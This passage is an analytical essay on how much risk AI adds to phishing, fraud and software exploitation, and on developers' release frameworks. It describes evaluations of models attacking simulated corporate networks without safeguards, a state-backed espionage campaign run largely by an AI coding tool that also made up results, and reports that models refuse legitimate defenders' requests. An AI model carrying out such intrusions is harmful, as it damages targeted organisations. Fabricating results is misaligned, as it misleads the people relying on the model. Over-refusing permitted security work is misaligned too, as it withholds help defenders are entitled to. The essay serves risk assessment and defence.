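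Although the automated emails were less persuasive than the researcher's, they could still produce more clicks. Spending seven minutes on each email, the researcher could write to eight or nine people an hour and expect about two clicks. One graphics processor, rented for an estimated $2 an hour, could write 80 emails in that time, enough for an expected eight clicks. It is also much easier for an attacker to rent more processors than to find more experts. This advantage disappears when there are few targets. Someone trying to deceive the five people who can approve a company's payments would do better with the expert.

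Other recent studies are less useful for judging marginal risk because they lack a suitable comparison. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers clicked on at least one, and about one email in 22 succeeded. The study had no group that received human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people but not whether it works better than human-written phishing.

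*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) did compare AI-written spear-phishing emails with real ones from a database of reported attacks, showing people one kind or the other and asking how suspicious the emails looked. But people judging an email in a study may behave differently from people hurrying through their inbox. The study used ratings because sending such emails to real targets would raise serious ethical concerns. NIST likewise notes in its draft guidance that realistically imitating a threat actor can be unethical if it would harm real people.

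### Turning a click into money

The click rates above measure how often people open a link. To profit, a criminal still has to get a password or a payment from the person and keep the money. Heiding and colleagues estimated the earnings with a model in which a successful phish pays $136. They had no credible data on how many clicks lead to money, so they used the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%, with a median of 2.35%.

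At the median rate, automated phishing earned $66 an hour and the expert's phishing lost $31 an hour, after subtracting an average US wage for the attacker's time. Across the study's scenarios, AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. Building the tool would cost about $16,000, so an attacker in a low-wage country would need roughly 10,000 targets to break even.

The comparison depends heavily on how the model counts labour. It assumes half an hour of work for each email the expert sends, although everyone in the experiment's expert group received the same email. If that half hour is divided among 25 recipients, the same formula gives the expert a profit of about $52 an hour, close to the automated tool's. The model also assumes 15 minutes for every generic email, although a criminal can send one text to thousands of people.

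More importantly, the model leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, as Heiding and colleagues acknowledge. At the median rate, the tool would send about 79 emails for each victim who paid, and the attacker would keep $132 after costs. If obtaining and hiding the money then took more than two and a half hours, the attacker would earn less than the average US wage. At the Russian wage the study also used, the limit would be about 23 hours. So a plausible amount of work after the click could remove the profit for some attackers but not others.

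A well-known argument about this later work predates language models. In *Is Everything We Know about Password Stealing Wrong?* (2012), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research pointed out that banks can usually reverse a transfer made with a stolen password. Thieves therefore depend on money mules, who receive the stolen funds and send them on in a form that nobody can reverse. They concluded that stolen passwords were not the bottleneck. Under the minimum model described earlier, a gang with mules for 50 accounts gains nothing if better emails bring it 10,000 passwords instead of 1,000.

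Banks also stop some scam payments before the money is sent. One participant who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, a retired physician aged 85, told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction. Czybik and colleagues recommend that organisations require a second form of identification at login and limit what each account can reach, so that one stolen password does less damage.

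The argument from cashing out is strongest for stolen bank passwords. It is weaker when the fraudster persuades the victim to make the payment, since the bank sees its own customer authorising it. Some attackers don't need to cash out. Heiding and colleagues mention the 2016 attack on John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, which aimed at disruption rather than money. For a spy or a saboteur, access to a single account may be enough, and more convincing messages lead directly to more harm.

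Cashing out may also become easier. If AI made the earlier steps much cheaper, criminals would have more reason to recruit mules or find other ways to move money. A shortage of mules would then delay the increase in harm rather than prevent it.

### Conversation, languages and imitation

Some frauds depend on weeks of conversation, in which the criminal gains the victim's trust before asking for money. This takes far more labour than writing a phishing email, so automation could save more. According to Heiding and Lermen, who worked with Reuters journalists, criminal groups in Southeast Asia have abducted people, held them in scam factories and forced them to use language models to deceive victims. The use of forced labour suggests that these frauds require a lot of work. The reports show that criminals use the models, but not how much more they steal as a result.

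Heiding and Lermen argue that models also remove language barriers that used to limit international fraud. This seems plausible, especially for languages that few fraudsters speak well. Criminals could already use translation software or hire native speakers, but neither would let one person hold hundreds of natural conversations in a language they did not know. Removing these barriers would expose more people to fraud, an effect that an experiment on English-speaking students could not detect.

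There is now good evidence that models can be more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, discussed it with a person or a model, and then rated their agreement again. The models shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers did.

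In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for fundraisers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Because participants gave up money, this result is closer to fraud than a change of opinion is.

The advantage seems to come from how much information the models can provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the two were about equally persuasive. This would help a fraudster, whose claims are mostly false.

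But none of the tasks was fraud. The participants had agreed to take part in a paid study and talked for a median of 10 to 14 minutes, whereas a fraudster first has to get a stranger to reply. Donating £1 to a familiar charity is also very different from sending one's savings to a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks and other restrictions on messaging platforms may keep a persuasive model from reaching people, and that reach often matters more than persuasiveness. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Fading may protect voters more than fraud victims, because a fraudster needs the effect to last only until the payment goes through.

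The supply of labour may matter more than the comparison with experts. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that persuasive models could relieve the shortage of human workers that has limited scams. Even a model no better than an ordinary scam worker could then add considerable risk, because it could talk to many more people at once. The gang would still need to cash out, but each victim of a long fraud may lose far more than $136, so the gang would have reason to do much more work.

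Voice and video imitation could add more marginal risk than AI-written text, even if the imitation is imperfect, because the pre-AI baseline is probably lower. A criminal could always telephone a grandmother and claim to be her grandson, but sounding like him was difficult, so people had good reason to trust a familiar voice. The experiments described above tested only text, so they do not measure this effect. Some defences work however good the imitation is. A grandmother who hangs up and calls her grandson's usual number will discover the fraud if he answers.

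### What fraud losses can show

Reported fraud is large enough that even a small proportional increase would matter. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over reported losing a total of nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. A 5% increase in those losses would add almost $250 million a year.

The average reported loss was about $33,000, roughly 245 times the $136 in Heiding and colleagues' profit model. Part of the gap probably exists because people are more likely to report large losses to the FBI. But the gap also suggests that much of the money comes from frauds more elaborate than a single email. Click rates may therefore be a poor guide to total harm, and experiments on long conversations may be more useful.

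Losses and reports have risen as AI has improved, but that does not establish that AI caused the rise. The FBI received about 115,000 phishing reports in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, according to Heiding and colleagues. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, near the end of that period, so something else must explain at least part of the increase. More people may have been online, criminals may have found new ways to receive payments, or victims may have become more willing to report.

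Any estimate of the harm AI added depends heavily on the estimate of what losses would have been without it. Suppose yearly losses from some fraud rise from $10 billion to $15 billion. If they would have reached $14 billion without AI, AI added $1 billion. If better checks by banks would have cut them to $8 billion without AI, AI added $7 billion. AI could even add a great deal of harm in a year when total losses fall.

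Counting the frauds in which criminals used AI would not settle the question either, because many of those criminals could have committed the same frauds without it. If they used AI in half of all frauds, but would have carried out 90% of those anyway with human-written messages, AI would be responsible for only 5% of the total.

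## Software exploitation, and how it differs from social engineering

Software exploitation means finding a flaw in software and using it to gain access or cause damage. It depends on mistakes that programmers and administrators have already made, whereas a phishing email works only if someone makes a mistake after it arrives. Many people could write a fraudulent email before language models existed, but few could do the hardest parts of software exploitation, so a model that does those parts well could add much more risk than one that writes good emails.

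### A scarce skill

Software exploitation has three main parts. The first is finding a flaw that lets an outsider take control. Large programs contain many errors, but only some of them allow this. The second is turning the flaw into an attack that works reliably on the target's systems, which often have protections against such attacks. The third starts once the attacker is inside. The first computer they reach rarely holds what they want, so they have to learn how the network is organised, gain more permissions and get to the valuable machines before anyone notices.

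Few people can do all of this. AISI says its expert-level cyber tasks typically require ten or more years of experience. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network described earlier. Many people with that ability have well-paid, legitimate jobs, which probably keeps the number of capable criminals low.

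But many break-ins don't need an expert. An attacker can use published tools against a known flaw that the victim never fixed, or log in with a stolen password and skip the first two parts. The scarcity applies mainly to new flaws and well-defended networks.

### The 2024 verdict and its assumptions

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find flaws in other software. Attackers had long used substitutes such as fuzzing tools, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, and free kits for testing a network's security. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated this work with an open-weight model. Sellers on the dark web claimed that their tools could do it, but it was unclear whether those tools relied on open-weight models.

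Defenders could use the same models. One team had already used a language model to extend a popular fuzzing tool, and Google had added language models to its malware-detection service. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, so they can search the code and watch for signs of intrusion. Many organisations have several layers of protection, so one flaw does not expose everything. Some also pay outsiders who report flaws.

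Kapoor and colleagues also doubted that keeping a model closed would help much. Security staff routinely look for flaws, so a developer that monitors its users would struggle to tell an attacker's requests from a defender's.

Kapoor and colleagues stated that their verdict assumed defenders would continue to have better access to the best detection tools and would invest in using them. It also assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The verdict covered only the search for software flaws, and they wrote that other cyber risks, such as malware, needed their own analysis.

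That verdict seems reasonable for early 2024. AISI reports that two years before its April 2026 evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. Models that weak could not upset the balance between attack and defence, whatever defenders did with them.

### From single tasks to whole attacks

Models have since improved on both short exercises and long attacks. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

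The longer tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack on the 32-step range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and a later version succeeded in six. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that in three of ten attempts the later version completed a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which the earlier version had never completed.

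AISI points out that such gains can come without a new release, since these were two versions of one model. An evaluator who tests a model once, before launch, could therefore underestimate the capabilities of the version people are using a month later.

The May post also describes a trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. AISI estimates how long an expert would need for each of its short exercises, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. In February 2026, it shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the length by almost six in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

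AISI does not know whether those two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and its measurements are least reliable for the most capable models. Only six of the exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the results comparable, so the results understate what a model can do with more tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a task length.

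The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* disputes that there was a sudden jump, arguing that recent models are in line with long-term trends. It cites a forecast from early 2025, which it considers largely correct, that scores on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. That benchmark tests programming in general, so it is less relevant than AISI's exercises. Both accounts may still be right, because steady improvement at each step of an attack can produce a sudden rise in complete attacks.

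### What the first ranges lacked

The 32-step range was an easier target than many real networks. It had no security staff defending it and little defensive software, and a model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. Each attempt began with the attacker already inside the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended organisations by itself once someone had gained access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

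The institute has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The attacker's task was to gain administrative control of the research section, and nobody had planted a route for it to find.

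OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the difference from the older model is too large to be chance. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

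Cost matters as much as the success rate. A typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Zero Energy is harder than the 32-step range, so a human expert would presumably need more than 20 hours. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, that is at least $2,000, about 12 times the cost of a typical successful run with the newer model. An attacker who has the model also doesn't have to find an expert willing to commit a crime.

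Some of the conditions made the result look more alarming than it should. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public versions, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had switched off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. A network configuration mistake let the models start closer to the target than AISI intended, though still without passwords. The network was small and did not use cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

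Other conditions probably held the models back. AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That floor applies to the models' capabilities. Their success rate in real attacks could still be lower, because an attacker would need to get past safeguards, gain access to the network and avoid detection.

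Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help, given the security the NCSC commonly sees. He also notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

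### Real software and the Critical rating

AISI's ranges are artificial, but the security company Irregular has tested GPT-6 Astra on current commercial products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The challenges contained no planted flaws, and some required discovering a new flaw.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
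|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty were imperfect, at least for AI. The zeros in the last row matter more. Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it was not able to successfully attack fully hardened targets.

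GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system. That flaw was still present in the newest version, so an attacker who found it could have gained access to servers at many organisations. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the people responsible for the products, who can then repair them.

GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, succeeding in 52% of exercises compared with 51%. Success in Irregular's exercises on finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Avoiding detection may therefore be the bottleneck for attackers who use the newest models, and it is also the skill that AISI's ranges have tested least. A sharp improvement in this skill would be a good reason to repeat earlier assessments.

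In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was delaying the model because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, has the same rating.

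The rating is strong evidence that capability has changed since 2024, because OpenAI had a commercial interest in a lower one. But it is a judgement of capability, not an estimate of how many more attacks will succeed.

These results also don't directly contradict the 2024 verdict, because Kapoor and colleagues were writing about open-weight models, and Mythos Preview and the Astra models are closed. The results are still relevant to it because open-weight models follow closed ones within months. Haigh expects open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

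### People with and without a model

None of these tests measured how much a model helps a human attacker. AISI did not try to measure this on Zero Energy. Trials with a control group are much rarer for hacking than for biology.

Competitions cannot show what people would gain from using AI, because they compare people with AI. In one organised by the training company Hack The Box in April 2025, AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges and performed about as well on them as 403 human teams, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). People did far better than AI on the final, multi-step challenges, but that result is probably out of date, given how models have since done on AISI's ranges.

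The ranges do suggest what a trial would find, at least for beginners. Someone with no training would almost certainly fail to finish the 32-step attack alone. If that person could start a model that finishes it six times in ten without help, their chance of success would rise from about zero to about 60%, even if they did not understand what the model was doing. By contrast, the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had to do the physical work themselves, because a model could only give them instructions.

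An expert who could finish the attack without the model would save time by using it. If the model did 15 of the 20 hours of work, the expert could carry out four times as many attacks in the same time. The same model would therefore let experts make more attempts, while adding to the number of capable attackers by helping people who couldn't finish the attack alone.

Both estimates leave out things that a real attacker needs. A beginner would also need a model without effective safeguards, a way into the network, and some idea of what to do with the stolen data. Murray and colleagues' nine models of cyberattacks included such factors, but they relied mostly on simulated experts and on the AI of late 2025.

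### The 2025 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to spy on about 30 organisations around the world. The company said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran without substantial human intervention.

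According to Anthropic, the model did 80% to 90% of the work. HSToday's *Chinese State Hackers Weaponized AI to Launch Dozens of Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that the model gathered information about the targets, wrote code to exploit flaws, collected passwords, moved through the networks and extracted data. People stepped in at only four to six decision points per target, or 120 to 180 for 30 targets.

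The attackers used the model alongside their ordinary tools. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Chinese hackers hijacked Claude to launch AI-orchestrated and automated cyberattacks* describes it working with software that scans networks and cracks passwords, both of which existed long before language models. The model automated the work between the tools, such as reading the output of one and choosing what to run next, which a skilled operator used to do by hand.

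Anthropic's figure of 80% to 90% is the model's share of the operations, not the share of the operators' time it saved. Saving that much time would let the same staff attack five to ten times as many targets, but the actual saving may have been smaller, because the remaining 10% to 20% of the operations may have taken much longer per step. The model also made things up. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, the attackers had to validate every result carefully, which reduced the time they saved.

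Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic* notes that Anthropic would not name the organisations or say what data the attackers might have taken, so outsiders could not judge the harm. Anthropic was also the only source for the main figures. It had reason to present the incident as important, since it sells AI for defence, but also to play it down, since the attackers had used its product.

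Michal Wozniak, an independent security analyst, dismissed the episode as exaggerated and called it advanced automation, not genuine intelligence. He was more worried about organisations installing AI tools they poorly understand. Whether the model was intelligent does not affect marginal risk, because automation is enough to increase the number of attacks. His objection would be stronger if ordinary scripts could have done the same work. Anthropic says the campaign depended on features that models lacked in 2024, which is evidence that scripts could not have done it, though this evidence again comes only from Anthropic.

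Marginal risk depends on the baseline here too. A state-sponsored group can usually hire skilled people, so without Claude it could probably have attacked some of these organisations anyway, with more staff or over a longer period. Fred Heiding, who led the phishing experiments described earlier, said that AI could now do tasks that only skilled human hackers could do before. Claude would have added far more to what a group without such people could do.

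The campaign also offers some evidence on whether closed models are safer. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and disrupted it during a ten-day investigation. Its monitoring came too late to prevent every intrusion, but Anthropic stopped the campaign, which it could not have done if the attackers had been running an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

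Attackers had begun to experiment with open-weight models by then. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and others have linked it to the Russian group APT28. Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, described the operation as "fairly primitive" (Infosecurity Magazine, *MITRE*). People had scripted all the important decisions, and the model handled only small tasks. Russo expected later systems to make more decisions themselves, so that the human attention available for each target would no longer limit attackers.

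By autumn 2026, attacks of that kind were common enough for the NCSC to issue guidance. Criminals had adopted "autonomous offensive frameworks", programs that let AI models operate conventional hacking tools, plan an attack and adapt when something fails. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that these frameworks began as legitimate tools for testing security and attackers often combine them with open-weight models. One security firm found more than 8,000 computers running such frameworks, but the count does not distinguish computers used by criminals from those used by testers.

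The NCSC's description of these attacks is the best available evidence of what AI has added in practice. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, the agency said that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools did not give attackers abilities that ordinary threat actors lacked. It said AI had made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The frameworks mostly exploited leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems.

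The added risk in these cases came from more attempts, probably by more people, without any new capability. An evaluator who looked only for new capabilities would have missed it. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably say that existing tools were already adequate for the task. The newer frameworks use the same kinds of tools but no longer need a person to operate them.

Well-known routes also account for most serious incidents. The NCSC's annual report for September 2025 to August 2026 found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote-access services (summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*). Phishing and account misuse do not require a software flaw, and attacks by the other two routes often use flaws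 that have long been public.

Easy ways into a system limit how much a model that is good at finding software flaws can add to attackers' abilities today. An attacker who can log in with a leaked password does not need a new flaw in a database. This limit would weaken if organisations improved their basic security, because attackers would have fewer easy ways in and more reason to use the model.

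The harm from a particular incident is harder to attribute to AI. In November 2026, an attack disrupted online services at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said AI tools appeared to have enabled it. The government has not identified the tools or methods involved, so it is not yet possible to say what AI added.

### The race to repair

Defenders can find flaws with the same models, and developers have tried to give them a head start. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with other companies, including rival laboratories. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses fewer cyber requests. Many of them had complained of high refusal rates from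 ordinary models, which shows that safeguards hinder defenders as well as attackers when a model can't distinguish between them.

AISI tried this kind of defence on its own research platform. Over two weeks, its staff used several frontier models to look for configuration errors in a test copy. They found and fixed several problems, including a previously unknown one that would have let a malicious user impersonate others. An attacker with the same models might have found it too, so fixing it removed some of the risk that those models had created.

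Finding a flaw does not repair it, however. The supplier has to write an update and each organisation has to install it, sometimes after checking that it will not break anything important. In the meantime, the announcement of an update also tells attackers that there is a flaw to look for. The number of break-ins therefore depends on which side is faster. If attackers can break into r organisations a day once they have a working method, then

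Break-ins = r × (day of repair − day attackers are ready)

or zero if the repair comes first. The table shows three hypothetical cases with r = 20, counting days from the announcement and assuming that everyone installs the update on the same day.

| | Attackers ready | Repair installed | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | Day 10 | Day 14 | 80 |
| Only attackers use AI | Day 1 | Day 14 | 260 |
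| Both use AI | Day 1 | Day 2 | 20 |

AI adds 180 break-ins if only the attackers speed up and prevents 60 if the defenders speed up enough. The capability is the same in the last two rows, but the marginal risk changes from positive to negative. This is why the NCSC now advises organisations to repair exposed systems within hours, not days. The agency warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense* that some of the work of an attack that used to take weeks can now take minutes.

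Real organisations will find it hard to move that fast. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* quotes Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calling it "an inconvenient truth" that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an attack fails, but a faulty automatic repair can shut down a hospital or a factory. Chismon expects the threat from AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence might struggle to keep up, unless defenders change their approach. The NCSC suggests automating the least risky actions first, which often means having the AI advise a person.

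Some systems will never be patched. ITPro's account of the annual report mentions old equipment in energy and other critical sectors that was never designed to connect to the internet. These systems stay exposed until someone replaces or disconnects them.

The three assumptions behind the 2024 verdict have therefore not held up equally well. Defenders do get early access to the best models, though usually only a selected group does, and the advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up. Many organisations have not invested enough to use that advantage. It is less certain whether the balance between attack and defence has changed dramatically, because the strongest evidence comes from tests without defenders. The verdict of low marginal risk depended on all three assumptions, so it is no longer safe to rely on, even for vulnerability detection alone.

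### Why equal gains add unequal risk

Software exploitation differs from social engineering in several ways that affect how much risk a given improvement in AI adds.

| | Social engineering | Software exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Prior supply | Large, since many people could already write fraudulent messages | Small for new flaws and hardened networks, large for known flaws and stolen passwords |
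| Bottleneck | Getting people to respond and turning access into money | Expert labour, and increasingly first access and avoiding detection |
| Automatic scoring | Difficult, because only a person's reaction shows whether a message works | Often easy, because a computer can check whether a method works on a test copy |
| Reach of one success | Usually one person or organisation | Potentially every organisation that uses the same software |
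| How defences recover | Slowly, through bank checks, stronger logins and changed habits | Quickly once people install a repair, but not on systems that nobody can repair |

The most important difference may be how many people already have the skill. Suppose 100,000 people can write a convincing fraudulent email and 1,000 can find and exploit a new software flaw. One model enables 10,000 more people to write such emails, and another enables 10,000 more to exploit new flaws. The first group grows by 10%, while the second becomes 11 times as large. If the new people in both groups are equally willing to do harm, the second model has changed the situation far more.

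Automatic scoring also helps explain why exploitation may improve faster with AI. If each attempt has a chance q of working and the model can tell whether it has worked, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt at an exploit has a 5% chance of working, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one success. An attacker can run them on a private copy of the software, where nobody sees the failures. Someone writing a phishing email can produce 50 versions just as easily, but has no reliable way to learn which is best without sending them to people. Czybik and colleagues needed thousands of recipients to measure such differences. Developers can also train models on exploitation tasks that a computer grades automatically, but automatic grading is much harder for deception.

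AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose steadily each time the computing budget was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker can therefore get better results from the same model by spending more on computing. This advantage shrinks on a live network, where each failed attempt may alert the defenders and the attacker has no private copy to practise on.

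The difference is greater still because one software flaw can expose many more victims than one deception. A convincing email to an accountant can cost one company a lot of money, but the fraudster has to start again with the next company. A flaw in a popular database, like the one Irregular reported, exposes everyone who uses it until they install the fix. Defenders also benefit from this shared software, since the supplier can protect all its customers with one update. Social engineering has no equivalent fix, because people who learn to recognise one kind of fraud can still fall for another.

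These differences suggest that the same gain in capability will usually increase risk by a larger proportion in software exploitation than in social engineering. But this can reverse, and in some cases it may already have.

A small relative increase in social engineering can add more harm than a large one in software exploitation, because fraud already causes such large losses. Suppose social engineering costs $10 billion a year and attacks through new software flaws cost $500 million. A model that increases social engineering losses by 10% adds $1 billion. A model that doubles losses from new software flaws adds $500 million, so it poses less marginal risk despite its larger relative uplift.

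Whether software exploitation or social engineering adds more marginal risk depends partly on who is attacking. An intelligence service with its own experts may gain little from a model that finds software flaws, but a lot from one that can hold hundreds of natural conversations in a language its officers don't speak. For a criminal gang without experts, the reverse is more likely.

Defenders could also use a new model to reduce the risk it adds. If a software company runs the model on its own code before the model is released and repairs whatever flaws it finds, attackers who later use the model will find fewer. A model that could find 50 flaws adds much less risk if the company has already removed 45 of them. This protection would last until a better model found flaws the first one missed, and it would not help customers who never install updates.

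Better software security could then make social engineering relatively more dangerous. If new flaws become rare and expensive, attackers have more reason to persuade an employee to let them in. A model that can sustain a long conversation or imitate a manager's voice would then remove the bottleneck for attacks on networks too, and some of its added harm would be recorded as hacking.

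## How developers and governments use marginal risk in release decisions

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will handle models that could help cause severe harm. Williams and colleagues counted 13 organisations with such a framework by October 2025. Under a typical framework, a developer sets a capability threshold, judges whether a new model has crossed it, and chooses safeguards based on that judgment.

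A developer can consider marginal risk at any of these points, and the choice affects what the public learns. If it sets its threshold relative to competitors' models, a new model that is no more dangerous than those does not cross the threshold, and the developer has nothing to announce. If it considers competitors' models only when choosing safeguards, it might still decide that strong safeguards would achieve little, but it would have to admit that its own model is dangerous and defend its choice of safeguards.

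### The clauses in six frameworks

At least six of the 13 frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table summarises the clauses that Williams and colleagues recorded in October 2025.

| Developer | Decision affected | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safeguards | Might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
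| OpenAI | Safeguards | Could adjust its requirements if another developer had a highly capable model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Security | Might adjust security levels if a model was not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Threshold | Counted only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario |
| Microsoft | Judging capability | Considered uplift over available tools and information, including open-weight models |
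| Amazon | Threshold | Counted only material uplift beyond public research or existing tools, such as internet search |

Developers revise these policies often. Anthropic published four new versions of its own between February and May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and a fifth in July. The wording for the other five companies dates from late 2025, so it may no longer be their policy.

Meta's test was the hardest for a model to meet. A model reached the "critical" level only if the harmful scenario would not occur "without this particular model". An attacker who could use either of two models doesn't depend on either one, so neither would qualify. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the test. They also noted that Meta weighed benefits as well as risks when releasing models below that level, and that this might make it more willing to release them with light safeguards. Since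 other developers compare their models with Meta's, its decisions could lead them to weaken their own safeguards.

OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, had the most conditions. To weaken its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that another developer had such a model, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. The clause also covered models at the Critical level, which GPT-6 Astra has since reached for cyber capability.

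Staying more protective than a careless competitor is an easy condition to meet. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of harmful requests and the competitor's stopped 50%, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 60% and still meet the condition, although 40 times as many harmful requests would get through. The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase matters more, but OpenAI itself would decide what counts as a meaningful increase.

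In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept the provision on security levels. It also argued that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

### Anthropic's rewrite

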